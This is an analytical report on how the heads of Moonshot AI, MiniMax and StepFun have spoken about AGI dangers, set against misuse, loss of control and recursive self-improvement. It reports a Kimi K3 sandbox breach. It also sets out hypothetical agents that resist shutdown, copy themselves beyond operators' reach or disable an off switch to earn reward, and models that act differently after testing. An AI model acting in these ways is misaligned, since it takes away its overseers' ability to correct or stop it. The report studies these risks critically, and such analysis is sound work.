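# What Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun say about the dangers of AGI

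## The three companies and the risks in question

Moonshot AI, MiniMax and StepFun are Chinese companies that develop large AI models and say their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that also develop such models, have publicly warned that AGI could do catastrophic harm or escape human control. The founders of the three Chinese companies have said much less about these risks, and their companies have published little about them.

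The three companies have not been completely silent. In October 2026 Moonshot stated a limit on the cyber abilities of its open models, and in December 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese rival of all three, published a policy that names loss of control. Before asking why the companies have said so little, we have to check whether each one has been silent on each kind of risk.

### The companies

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in early 2023 with Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, and is still its chief executive. Sun (2024), in *Humans Finds AI Not Trustworthy*, dates the founding to March, while Tech Buzz China's *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)* (2026) dates it to April. Yang took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, spent time at Google's and Meta's research labs, and co-wrote Transformer-XL and XLNet, two much-cited papers on language models. The company's Chinese name means "the dark side of the moon",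 and in AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder* Yang likens AGI to it, mysterious and full of potential. Moonshot's first product, the chatbot Kimi, came out in October 2023 and could take in 200,000 Chinese characters at once. The company's models are now also called Kimi. Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, and 聯合新聞網's *月之暗面傳啟動港股IPO 最快第4季掛牌* dates K2.5, K2.6 and K3 to January, April and July 2026. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. In blind comparisons cited in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), developers preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding. Moonshot AI commits itself, on its page for open-source projects, to "solving ambitious 'moonshot' problems that will lead humanity to AGI".

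MiniMax is slightly older. Yan Junjie founded it in late 2021 after leaving SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company where he had risen to vice president, according to Tech Buzz China's *YAN Junjie (闫俊杰)* (2026). The World Economic Forum's *MiniMax* dates the founding to December 2021, while the company's own *Company Profile* gives early 2022. Yan is chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. The company's shares have traded in Hong Kong since 9 January 2026. It sells more directly to consumers than its reputation for technical models would suggest. Besides the M series of language models (M1 in June 2025, then M2, and M3.1 Flash in October 2026), it runs Talkie, an app in which users chat with avatars, and Hailuo AI, which makes video. MiniMax claims more than 300 million users on its website, which is hard to reconcile with Tech Buzz China's figure of 2.36 billion.

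MiniMax describes its work as "building toward artificial general intelligence", under the slogan "Intelligence with Everyone". Two and a half years after its founding, the company called the slogan "the most efficient and the only way to realize AGI" in *3 billion interactions*. On that view, mass use is part of how AGI is reached, and the company has no reason to wait until AGI is finished before releasing it.

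Jiang Daxin, a former global vice president at Microsoft, founded StepFun in Shanghai in 2023 and is its chief executive. Yin Qi, a co-founder of the computer-vision company Megvii, became chairman in January 2026. Yin sets the overall pace of strategy and the technical direction, according to 凤凰网's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026), so both men's statements are relevant to StepFun's views. The company makes language models under the name Step, along with speech and image-editing models. Caixin's *StepFun Aims to Bring AI to the Masses With Smartphone* (2026) reports that it launched a phone in July with its own operating system and AI agent. StepFun released its newest flagship model, Step 5, on 1 December 2026. Developers had already been using an early version on coding platforms under the name HungerG, without knowing who made it, according to City News Service's *StepFun Claims 'HungerG'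 Ahead of Flagship AI Model Launch*. StepFun also gives AGI as its aim.

### The risks

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes or enables harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or the failure of critical infrastructure. For example, a model could guide a small group through making a pathogen that then kills millions. The term covers harm on this scale however it comes about.

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. For example, a criminal gang might have a model find the flaws in a hospital's software and write the code that locks its patient records. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down an AI system. This could happen if operators order an AI agent to stop after it has already copied itself to servers they cannot reach. The gang's model does what its user wants, whereas nobody wants what the escaped agent does.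 Either kind of harm can be small or catastrophic, and a measure against one may not prevent the other, since a model that refuses every criminal could still resist its own operators.

Content safety means keeping a model from producing illegal, politically forbidden, false or offensive output. Sternlicht (2025), in *China's MiniMax debuts M1 AI model*, reported that when Fortune asked Talkie whether Uyghurs faced forced labour in Xinjiang, the bot replied that it did not believe so and asked to change the subject. Sternlicht attributed such answers to Chinese censorship rules, which bind every model made in the country. Content safety is the one kind of safety that a Chinese developer must address to stay in business, so its appearance in a company's documents is little evidence of what the company itself worries about. Content safety and misuse overlap when a model refuses, for example,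 to explain how to build a bomb. A passage about such a refusal belongs under content safety if the concern is that the text itself breaks a rule, and under misuse if the concern is what somebody could do with the answer.

How a company releases a model affects what it can do about any of these risks. A developer that releases a model with open weights publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Moonshot put Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Late that evening the programmer Willison (2026) noted that OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, was already offering K3 from seven providers, most of them at Moonshot's price. Any filter Moonshot runs on its own service does not protect people who use K3 through another company, and Moonshot cannot recall copies of the weights.

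The K3 licence puts a commercial condition on large hosts. According to Sacra's *Moonshot AI*, a business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over twelve months. This condition is one reason to describe K3 as "open weights" rather than "open-source", the term used in the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

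The other two companies also publish weights. StepFun released those of Step 5 Preview on 15 October 2026, as the technology site IT之家 reported in *阶跃 Step 5 Preview 大模型权重开放，支持 100 万 token 上下文窗口*. MiniMax announced the same month that it intended to publish the weights of M3.1 Flash, according to Infobae's *La china MiniMax lanza una IA más rápida y barata* (2026). The weights of Step 5 itself were still closed on 3 December, though StepFun had promised to publish them later, as a Russian technology site reported in *StepFun выпустила ИИ-модель Step 5 с 600 млрд параметров* (2026). The weeks between launching a model on a hosted service and publishing its weights matter for safety because they are the developer's last chance to find a dangerous ability and still hold the model back.

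A frontier safety policy is a company's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. For example, a company might specify a level of hacking skill, describe the test for it, and commit to withholding the weights of any model that reaches that level.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so it can describe a machine that does no harm or a system that keeps attackers out. Some compounds are more specific, such as *neirong anquan* (content safety), *shuju anquan* (data security) and *wangluo anquan* (cybersecurity). But *rengong zhineng anquan* can mean either AI safety or AI security, and often only the context shows which. A company's passage on *anquan* may therefore be about censorship or the storage of users' data, and not mention catastrophic risk.

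Searching for the word *anquan* (safety or security) can mislead, as coverage of StepFun's Step 5 launch shows. In IT之家's report, *阶跃星辰发布新一代旗舰模型 Step 5*, the word occurs only as part of the term for cybersecurity, which StepFun promotes as one of the abilities it has extended, along with scientific research and AI development. MiniMax likewise listed cybersecurity among the improvements in M3.1 Flash. A model that is better at finding software flaws helps defenders but is also more useful to attackers, so a passage that looks like attention to safety may describe an ability that increases the risk of misuse.

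English-language reporting can also blur this distinction. The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* cites a report by The Information that Chinese regulators have opened a data-security probe into DeepSeek and Moonshot, and in the same sentence mentions wider concerns over "governance and safety". The probe may show that the government is pressing Moonshot on how it handles data, but it is not evidence that the government or Moonshot is thinking about loss of control.

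### A scale for the evidence

The scale below was created for this report, and no company or regulator uses it. It sorts statements, such as interview answers and stock-exchange filings, by the kind of risk the speaker or company addresses. If a statement covers several kinds, it goes in the lowest row of the table that applies.

| What the statement addresses | A passage that would count |
|---|---|
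| No risk | A launch post that lists coding scores, speed and price |
| Content safety | A promise to filter illegal or politically forbidden answers |
| Misuse | A warning that attackers could use the model to break into networks |
| Loss of control | A plan for stopping an agent that resists shutdown |

The rows are ordered from the risks a Chinese developer has to deal with anyway to those it could most easily leave out, not by severity. A pathogen made with a model's help, for example, counts as misuse and could kill far more people than an agent that escapes its operators' control for an afternoon.

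It also matters whether each statement comes with a test result or a limit that the company sets itself. A founder who says in an interview that AGI could be dangerous has committed to nothing. If a company publishes the share of hacking tasks that its model completed, outsiders can check the figure, and if it promises to withhold the weights above a certain score, they can hold it to that. So a tested and binding statement about misuse can be worth more than a passing remark about loss of control.

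Headlines are a poor guide to where a statement belongs on the scale. The title of Sun's May 2024 article suggests that Yang warned that people find AI untrustworthy. Yang did say this at a closed-door event, but he blamed a lack of robustness and was discussing what makes a good product, so the remark counts as addressing no risk.

### What silence can show

Here, "silence" means that a search of Chinese and English sources found no statement. The search covered the founders' interviews and speeches, the companies' model releases and technical reports (which describe how a developer built and tested a model), results from outside testers, public pledges, and listing documents. A founder may still have spoken at a private dinner or in a video that nobody transcribed.

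A founder's public silence about a risk does not settle what he believes. It is stronger evidence that he is unworried if he would have been likely to speak up when worried. Suppose, using invented figures, that an unworried founder stays silent in 95 cases out of 100. If a worried founder would stay silent in only 10, silence is 9.5 times as likely to come from the unworried one, and it is good evidence. If a worried founder would stay silent in 70, the ratio falls to about 1.4, and silence is weak evidence. Nobody has measured the real rates, which probably differ between the companies. Sternlicht found little public information about Yan in June 2025, whereas Yang has given long interviews about AGI, so a gap in Yang's record is stronger evidence than a gap in Yan's.

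Tang Feihu, who had led Moonshot's relations with outside developers, left in late November 2026 after a dispute over his social-media posts. According to 联合早报's *Kimi前工程师唐飞虎因争议言论离职 转投Anthropic*, he wrote that anyone who wants to voice personal opinions freely online has to separate himself from the Kimi identity. The dispute was about American restrictions on Chinese users, not AI risk, and an employee is in a weaker position than a founder. Still, his departure is some reason to expect that people at Moonshot are careful about what they say publicly, which lowers the ratio.

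StepFun has an internal test built from its teams' real work on model training and AI infrastructure, and it reported that Step 5 scored 49.4% on it, up from 33.3%. The test bears on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. Outsiders know about the test because StepFun chose to publish the score. The company could also run tests for dangerous abilities and publish none of them, and outsiders couldn't distinguish that from running no tests at all. The difference would also matter little to someone who downloads the weights, since he can't learn what the model is able to do from an unpublished result.

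## Yang Zhilin of Moonshot on AGI and its dangers

Yang Zhilin ended a speech in Beijing in January 2026 by acknowledging that AGI could threaten humanity and arguing for building it anyway. In a long interview about AGI two years earlier, he named no dangers, even when the interviewers asked what AGI would do to human society. He did, however, explain how he thought about alignment and about models that improve themselves.

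### The route to AGI in the 2024 interview

Overseas Unicorn, a Chinese technology publication, released the interview on 21 February 2024, when Moonshot was less than a year old. ChinaTalk published it in English as *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. In it, Yang described a route to AGI in three levels but did not define the term.

The first level combines next-token prediction with the scaling law. In next-token prediction, a model learns by guessing the next token, a short piece of text. The scaling law describes the regular way a model's errors shrink as developers add computing power, data and parameters. Every developer shares this level, and Yang thought OpenAI led on it because it had invested for longer. The second level has two unsolved problems, which are how to represent everything in a single form, as a computer does with zeros and ones, and how to overcome the shortage of data through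 what he called AI's "self-evolution". The third level holds the abilities that users notice, such as planning over many steps, acting as an agent, and handling a long context (the material a model can take into account at once). Yang put great weight on context, and said that with a context of a billion tokens, today's problems would no longer be problems.

Yang expected a fully realised AGI to cost tens of billions of dollars. Asked where Moonshot's path would differ from OpenAI's, he said that the two companies' values differed somewhat, as well as their technology. He meant their approach to business, since Moonshot wanted to combine OpenAI's idealism about technology with the business philosophy of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. He did not mention OpenAI's public statements about the risks of AGI.

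Self-evolution is the part of this route that matters most for safety. Yang pictured current AI as a black box with two cables, one for power and one for data. The next generation would have to work with the data cable unplugged, turning electricity alone into intelligence. He estimated that by 2025 or 2026 most of a model's computation might go into data that the model itself had generated. He also thought that by 2026 a developer might spend ten times as much on running a model as on training it, and that much of that running would produce training data instead of serving users.

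Yang made both of his main remarks on this subject in answer to practical questions. When interviewers asked whether energy would become a bottleneck, he replied that a developer could spread this kind of computation over many sites. When they later asked how many more people Moonshot needed, he said not many, because once the data cable was out, models from about the GPT-6 generation onwards would "evolve on their own" and surpass what people can do.

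Yang was predicting recursive self-improvement, and he used the prediction as a reason to keep the company small. People who worry about loss of control see recursive self-improvement as one of the main ways it could happen, because each round may leave less time to check the result before the next one starts. Yang did not say who would check a model that writes its own training data, and the interviewers did not ask. On the scale set out earlier, the passage counts as addressing no risk, although its subject is close to the most serious one.

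### Alignment as a question of data

The interviewers came closest to discussing safety when they asked Yang about Anthropic's emphasis on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. They said the emphasis had caused debate. "Interpretability is fundamentally about trust," Yang replied. He argued that if a model never or hardly ever made things up, nobody would need to interpret it, because everything it said would be correct. He added that a model's written-out reasoning is already a form of interpretability. In his view, more scale would stop models from making things up, and alignment (training a model to behave as people want) has its own scaling law, so developers can solve it as long as they find the right data.

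This is a reasonable position for a chatbot that answers questions. False answers were a common complaint about such products in early 2024, and better training has reduced them. The position works less well for the agents on Yang's third level. An agent with access to a company's servers could report accurately on every file it opened and still carry on after being told to stop, so its owner would be wrong to trust it. Safety researchers who study interpretability want to look inside a model partly because it may behave differently after testing, and because its written reasoning may leave out what drove its choice.

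People can usually identify "the right data" for hallucinations, the false statements that models produce, because they can look up the facts. It is much harder to write examples of good behaviour for a system that is more capable than the people writing them. Yang said in the same interview that alignment data costs more than ordinary training data, and he hoped that machine-generated data would cut the cost by several orders of magnitude. But a model that generates the examples may also pass on its own errors about what counts as good behaviour, and more of the same data would not correct them.

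So "alignment" has to be read as carefully as *anquan*. Yang used the word, but he was describing accuracy, so the passage belongs in the row for no risk. A few months later, at the closed-door event that Sun reported, he similarly attributed people's distrust of AI to a lack of robustness.

One question, late in the conversation, invited him to talk about harm. The interviewers asked whether the pursuit of AGI was a trillion-dollar gamble, and whether he had considered its ultimate impact on human society. He called only one effect almost certain, a rise in productivity. He said a single piece of software might now have the intelligence of 1,000 programmers, and might in future have that of a million. Fewer people might work purely for money, and more of life might take place in digital or intellectual spaces. He also said that training on many languages and cultures would inevitably influence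 values and perspectives, and that he firmly believed AGI would be global.

Every item on that list is either good or neutral. Yang was answering an open question, so his silence about danger means more than it would if nobody had asked, and it is fair evidence that danger was not at the front of his mind in February 2024. The evidence would be stronger if he had been asked about danger directly. The question also began with money, which gave a founder with investors an obvious reason to talk about returns.

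Yang did show some unease about AI companions. He wanted users to trust an AI enough to tell it anything, and he thought users and AI should end up as friends. But when discussing Pi, a companion chatbot from the American company Inflection, he doubted that society would accept assigning each person a lifelong companion, which he found somewhat against human nature. His concern was what people would accept in a product, and he did not go on to discuss what a company or an AI system could do with everything users had confided.

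### A process without a finish line

When the Overseas Unicorn interviewers compared training a large model to a moon landing, which either succeeds or fails, Yang took up the comparison. In a later 90-minute interview about Kimi K2 and agents, held in 2025, he instead described AGI as a process without a finish line.

If AGI were a single event, a developer could promise to complete certain checks before it. But if AGI is a gradual process, there are no natural points for these checks, so the developer has to choose them, as it would in a frontier safety policy. A developer that thinks of AGI as a process can still adopt strict safety rules, but they are easy to put off because each new model is only a little more capable than the last.

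### The speech at AGI-Next

Yang gave a keynote at AGI-Next, a summit on advanced AI in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Tsinghua University and Zhipu, a Beijing start-up that had recently gone public, hosted the summit, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. The other keynote speakers were Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent.

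Most of Yang's speech was about engineering. In the transcript in Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026), he describes the scaling law as a way of converting energy into intelligence. High-quality data is growing more slowly than models are, so he wanted to get more out of each token. Moonshot had adopted Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training), and had reached the same level of error with half the data, which Yang counted as equivalent to having twice as much. The other half of his plan was long context. He said the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, predicts no better than the older LSTM design over the first hundred tokens of a text. It does better on longer texts, which agents need. Multiplying the two gains, he said, would give the best agents.

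Yang was proud of what the resulting models could do. He said he could not solve 99% of the problems on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, while Moonshot's model had reached 45%. K2 Thinking could take two or three hundred steps with software tools and correctly solve problems "that I completely do not understand". Someone who cannot follow an exam solution can still mark it against the answer key, but there is no answer key for three hundred steps that an agent takes on a live computer network. Yang presented the model's ability to solve problems he could not understand as a success, but it also makes human oversight difficult.

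Just before the end, Yang said that creating a model is "essentially about creating a worldview": what one thinks is good, how a good AI should perform, and what values it should pursue. Alignment researchers ask the same questions, but Yang used them to discuss style, and cited Steve Jobs on taste. He said that electricity is the same whether it comes from Shenzhen or Beijing, but that a chief executive's intelligence differs from a designer's or a musician's. He wanted future models to have more taste of their own.

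In 2024 he had predicted that within fifty years AGI would be "no different from electricity today". That remark was about markets and the 2026 one was about the content of answers, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but he had clearly become more interested in how models differ. The comparison with taste works less well for safety. Developers can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot should be witty, but if a company chooses badly when setting rules against helping someone shut down a hospital's network, people outside the company bear the consequences.

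The other speakers also discussed matters that bear on control, mostly as research goals. Tang wanted a machine that could define "its own reward functions", the rules that score a model's behaviour during training, and even its own training tasks. He did not mention in his keynote that such a machine could set rewards its makers do not want. He hoped that models would develop self-awareness, and thought that AI might one day be conscious. On the panel afterwards, Yao said that Claude, Anthropic's model, had already written 95% of the code for the Claude project, and called this more a gradual change than a sudden leap.

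### The case for going on

Yang ended by telling the audience that he often talks with Kimi, Moonshot's own model, and describing one exchange. He had told it that everybody was now working on AGI and ASI (artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability), which might lead to a better future in which "we can explore the universe together" but could also threaten humanity. By his account, Kimi replied that AI may be more than an ordinary tool and can raise the limits of human civilisation, and that it could help with incurable cancers, energy, and social problems that need better design. The reply continued, in Wallstreetcn's English text, "my answer is that I would still choose to continue development".

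It is unclear whether the answer was Yang's or Kimi's, because the English is rough and "my" could refer to either. ChinaTalk took the passage as Yang quoting Kimi, which fits the wording better, since the lines just before it are from Kimi's point of view. Either way, Yang endorsed the answer. He called it very enlightening, then said he hoped to improve the models from K4 and K5 to K100 over the next ten to twenty years.

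Kimi's part in the argument does not strengthen it, because Moonshot trained the model and the training shaped what it says about whether companies like Moonshot should continue. A different prompt might well have produced a more cautious reply. The passage does show that Yang had asked the question and chose to end a technical talk with it.

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. AGI could pose a threat to humanity.
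2. It could also raise the upper bound of what human civilisation can achieve.
3. To give up developing it is to give up that upper bound.
4. All technological breakthroughs carry risks, and people may manage these ones well along the way.
5. So people should continue, and should not let fear bring progress to a halt.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which allows only two choices, going on or giving up for good. A developer could also go on more slowly, or hold back a particular model until it has passed certain tests. A two-year delay would mean losing two years of benefits, but it would not lower the upper bound.

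Some invented figures show how much this matters. Count a future in which AGI goes well as 1, a catastrophe as 0, and a future without AGI as 0.5. If going on at full speed carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, its expected value is 0.95, far above the 0.5 for giving up, so Yang's argument easily holds for that comparison. Now suppose that a delay for safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3% but loses 1% of the benefits. Its expected value is 0.97 × 0.99, or about 0.96, slightly better than going on at full speed. If the delay loses 3% of the benefits instead, the value falls to about 0.94 and going on is better. The right choice depends on how dangerous AGI is, how much a delay would reduce the danger, and how much of the benefits would be lost, and Yang gave no view on any of these.

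The fourth step has a different weakness. People have mostly learned to manage risky technologies by making mistakes and correcting them. Engineers studied boilers that burst and aircraft that crashed, and they built safer ones. That method requires survivors who can learn from the accident, but the first step of the argument concerns a threat to humanity as a whole, where people might not get a second chance. The history of other technologies therefore supports the claim for ordinary harms, including quite large ones, but provides little evidence about the harm Yang had just named. The claim that people "may manage the risks well" is also weak because it is true even if they probably won't, and Yang mentioned no test, rule or research programme that would make success more likely.

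Yang's argument is partly right. While developers wait, people will die of illnesses that AI might have cured, and a person who talks only about danger leaves those deaths out. Yang could also have argued that a pause by Moonshot alone would achieve little because its rivals would carry on, which would have weakened the case for delay in the example above. Instead, he spoke as though humanity were making one decision together.

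Yang's remark that AGI could threaten humanity probably belongs in the last row of the scale, loss of control. He named AGI itself as the possible threat, rather than the people who might misuse it, but he did not say how the harm would come about. He gave no test result or limit with the remark. He did not join the panel that followed, so its moderator could not ask him which risks he meant or what Moonshot was doing about them.

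Even so, the passage shows that Yang knows the argument that AGI could be catastrophic, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain why he has said so little elsewhere. He put the argument to his own model and gave its reply to a hall full of colleagues, and his answer is to carry on developing AGI.

### After January 2026

On 18 March Yang returned to the subject of engineering, explaining at the chipmaker Nvidia's conference how Moonshot had built Kimi K2.5. He wanted to scale three things together: the efficiency of each token, long context, and swarms of agents that divide a task among themselves (Li, 2026, *月之暗面Kimi杨植麟 GTC 2026 演讲*). A week later he spoke at the opening of the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, under the title "Open-source AI: accelerating the exploration of the upper limit of intelligence". He said that building large models is essentially turning more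 energy into intelligence, and that developers can now challenge technical standards they have relied on for about ten years (Li, 2026, *2026中关村论坛|杨植麟*).

One passage from Yang's speech at the forum touches on human control, though he was talking about research methods. GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026) reports him saying that the industry used to rely on large amounts of internet data and a small amount of manual labelling, with people judging whether the results matched human values and preferences. He believed that these methods were changing and that AI would play a bigger role in research. In 2024 he had predicted models that evolve on their own, and here he described human judgement of values as part of the older way of working. If AI systems take over some of that judging, somebody still has to check that they judge as people would want, which gets harder as the models improve.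 The passages that Li and GMT8 Press report from these two speeches don't address any risks.

Yang's wording changed on only one point between 2024 and 2026. When he was asked about the effects of AGI in 2024, he didn't mention any danger, but in January 2026 he brought the danger up himself. He remained as confident about building more capable models. In 2024 he expected more scale and better data to solve alignment, and in 2026 he expected people to manage the risks while they kept building. He didn't describe safety work in either year as something that might have to come first.

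All of these speeches came before the launch of Kimi K3 in July, so they don't show what Yang thought of the events that followed. K3 has since breached a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment for testing. That breach was one of the incidents that prompted Thorbecke's column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), which also covers warnings about AI from two other leaders of Chinese technology companies, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eric Xu of Huawei. Chinese policymakers have also been preparing for some of the risks that researchers at Anthropic warn about, The Straits Times reported in September in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Yang has far more occasion to talk about loss of control than he had in February 2024, so silence now would be stronger evidence than it was then. Moonshot's written limit on the cyber abilities of its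 open models, from October 2026, is already more specific than anything he said at AGI-Next.

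## The heads of MiniMax and StepFun on AGI and its dangers

Yan Junjie of MiniMax and Jiang Daxin of StepFun both want AI agents that work for longer and direct more of their own work. Published accounts of three occasions when Yan talked about AGI, and two when Jiang did, contain nothing about what to do if such agents escape human control. A possible exception is a long conversation in December 2025, in which Yan reportedly admitted that he was afraid of models that surpass people. Much less is on record from StepFun than from MiniMax, especially from StepFun's chairman, Yin Qi.

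### Hinton and Yan in Shanghai

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. He warned that AI agents would want to survive and gain more control, because both would help them reach the goals people had given them. He compared humanity to someone raising a tiger cub, who must either get rid of the cub or make sure it never wants to kill them. Because he thought AI was too useful for people to get rid of, he urged countries to work together on training it not to want to take over. He believed they could do this without telling each other how to make AI more intelligent.

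Hinton's argument applies even to an AI that doesn't hate people or fear death. Suppose an agent earns one point for each task it finishes, and finishes ten on a normal day. If there is a one-in-five chance that its operator will switch it off at midday, after five tasks, its expected score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 points. If it disables the switch, its expected score is 10. An agent that has learned only to collect points therefore gains a little by disabling the switch, although nobody gave it survival as a goal. Whether real models learn to behave like this depends on their training, for instance on whether developers penalise any attempt to touch the switch and whether the penalty still works in situations that are new to the model.

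Yan gave a keynote titled "Everyone's AI" on the opening day of the same conference. In the transcript that MiniMax (2025) published, he mentions Hinton only once, saying that he was among the first doctoral students in China to concentrate on deep learning when Hinton "began designing AlexNet", an image-recognition network that helped start the present boom in AI. He doesn't mention Hinton's warning. Speakers usually write keynotes in advance, so this omission alone is weak evidence. But Hinton had been giving much the same warning since he left Google in 2023, and Yan had probably heard it before.

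Part of the speech described progress that makes Hinton's warning more pressing. Yan said that people face natural limits on how fast they can learn or work, and that AI does not. MiniMax's models were already helping to build better ones, with AI supporting or generating over 70% of the company's code and 90% of its data analysis. "Supporting" is broad enough that the code figure may include programmers merely accepting a suggested line. Still, Yan was describing an early form of recursive self-improvement, and he cheerfully concluded that the ceiling was "nowhere in sight".

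Yan also said that the people who train models had spent the previous year labelling data, but that models now did the basic labelling themselves while people supervised their reasoning. He described this as a shift from providing answers to "teaching models how to think". MiniMax also trained models in software environments and games, where a model tries things out and learns from the results, and Yan said this worked well when the goals were clear. The agent in the example above learns the same way. A clear goal makes its progress easy to measure, but the measure may leave out something its makers care about, such as whether it leaves the switch alone.

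TMTPost's *AI Will Become More Accessible, and AGI Is Inevitable, Says MiniMax CEO* (2025) quotes Yan as saying that AGI "will definitely be realized". In MiniMax's English transcript, he is a little more cautious, saying "we believe AGI will become a reality" and beginning the next sentence with "if AGI is achieved". The difference may come from translation. In both versions, Yan says little about whether AGI will arrive and much more about who will have it.

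### Yan's case against a monopoly

Yan said that no single company would monopolise AI, and gave three reasons. Developers align their models to different goals, such as reliability, emotional intelligence or imagination, so different models will continue to coexist. Advanced applications increasingly combine several specialised models, which makes it harder for any one model to dominate. And open-source developers are catching up quickly, even if the best performance may still come from closed models.

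Yan also said that the price of running a leading model had fallen tenfold in a year, and he thought it could fall tenfold again within another year or two. The cost of training a single model had stayed fairly steady, and much of the extra computing power was going into experiments. Good ideas and well-designed experiments can partly make up for a shortage of chips, so he expected companies with less computing power to keep up.

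These reasons give more support to the claim that there will be many kinds of AI than to the claim that many people will control it. One company could sell both a reliable model and an imaginative one, and could own all the specialised models in a combined system. A cheap service can also have a single owner. Open weights spread control, but only while some companies are willing to publish them and can stay close to the leaders. Yan later became more guarded about this, saying in November 2026 that closing the last 5% of the gap with American models might be much harder than closing the first 95%, according to 字母榜's *闫俊杰最新访谈* (2026).

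When Yan spoke of "alignment objectives", he meant a product's character, much as Yang Zhilin did when he compared models by their taste. Hinton was asking how to make sure that an AI never wants to take control from people, and a model could be witty or reliable and still want that.

Sharing AI widely could still raise or lower the risk of losing control. If one company had the only AGI, its mistakes would affect everybody, and no rival system could help to contain them. But each additional developer is another place from which an agent could escape. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of letting an agent escape, independently of the others. With twenty developers, the chance of at least one escape is about 18%. If the other developers stop nine escapes in ten, the chance of one that nobody stops falls to about 2%, which is still twice the risk with a single developer. They would have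 to stop about nineteen in twenty to bring it down to 1%. To support the argument, Yan would therefore need to explain how developers would contain each other's failures, particularly when anyone can run the model on their own machines, but the speech includes no such explanation.

The scale has no row for concentrated power, which some researchers count among the catastrophic risks of AI. Yan treated monopoly mainly as a question of who would benefit, and said AGI "must serve the many, not the few". His speech belongs in the row for no risk, though he showed concern that AGI could turn out badly for people with no share in it.

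### The conversation with Luo Yonghao

In December 2025 Yan talked for about four hours with Luo Yonghao, an entrepreneur who once ran the phone maker Smartisan and now hosts long interviews. Yan reportedly admitted that he was afraid of models that surpass people. This is closer to Hinton's concern than any other remark by Yan, Jiang or Yin covered here.

A programmer might fear models that surpass people because his own skills will lose their value, or because nobody will be able to stop the models, and only the second is a fear of losing control. It isn't clear from a second-hand report which Yan meant, or whether he proposed to do anything about it, so his remark shouldn't yet count as a statement on loss of control. Even if he did mean loss of control, the remark would be like Yang's at AGI-Next that AGI could threaten humanity, an admission with no test or limit attached.

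Still, the report is a good reason not to claim that Yan has never worried in public. Founders may also be more likely to talk about danger in long conversations. Over four hours, a host can follow up on a doubt, and the guest doesn't have to use every answer to sell something. Yan had less opportunity to discuss doubts in his keynote and his later interviews about business.

### AI that makes AI

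The *Global Times*, a newspaper under the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, interviewed Yan in late January 2026. The week before, he had spoken at a meeting where Premier Li Qiang asked experts and business leaders for comments on the government's annual work report and its draft five-year plan. In Yang Shasha's *MiniMax稀宇科技创始人闫俊杰接受《环球时报》独家专访* (2026), Yan said the next breakthrough would depend on whether developers could use AI to make AI. He described an "AI researcher" that explores and learns on its own and uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on a larger scale. He said some people in the industry expected disruptive progress in 2027.

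Yan attributed that last remark to others, but a heading in the article turns it into a flat forecast that disruptive progress will come in 2027. He did make the AI researcher a goal, and said that MiniMax would keep exploring the frontier of intelligence. In 2025 he had described models helping with code and data. The AI researcher would also choose what to explore, and people would then have to judge both the quality of its work and whether it was working on the right thing.

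Yan did mention that human experts oversaw the quality and direction of the synthetic training data that MiniMax routinely produced with AI tools. He presented this approach as a way around the shortage of data. The experts could also catch harmful patterns before a model learns them, but only if the company asks them to and gives them time. Yan said that nearly 400 employees could do the work of 1,000, partly because "agent interns" wrote code and screened job applications. On those figures, each employee is responsible for about two and a half times as much work, which leaves less time to check each piece.

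The *Global Times* asked Yan about the company's young staff, the shortage of computing power, competition with American companies and whether AI was a financial bubble, but not about safety. His silence about danger is therefore weaker evidence than Yang's in 2024, when the interviewers had asked about AGI's ultimate effect on society. Even so, Yan could have raised the subject when he was asked about the next breakthrough. Someone who thought of self-improving AI mainly as a danger would probably have added a word of caution there, but Yan went straight on to his plans for 2026.

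He also called AGI, if people achieve it, "infrastructure for all humanity". Like his speech in Shanghai, the phrase is about access. It doesn't cover planning for failure, which people also expect of infrastructure.

### Open weights until AGI

In July 2026 Yan said he would take no salary until AGI was achieved (Shen, 2026, *MiniMax CEO gives up salary as stock plunges 80% from peak*). MiniMax was trying to raise up to $2 billion at the time. Yan also pledged 5% of his shares to staff and open source (Dina, 2026, *MiniMax raises $2bn as its CEO forgoes pay until AGI*). Forgoing a salary showed investors that he was committed to AGI, and it made his pay depend on when MiniMax or somebody else achieves it.

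Keeping such a promise requires a way to tell when AGI has arrived. Yan gave his test that autumn on *Invest in Progress*, the podcast of the British investment trust Scottish Mortgage. According to 字母榜, the test is whether AI can develop new theories, so that new scientific breakthroughs come mainly from AI. An AI that could do most office work, or break into most company networks, might still fail this test, so a model could be very dangerous well before it counted as AGI by Yan's definition.

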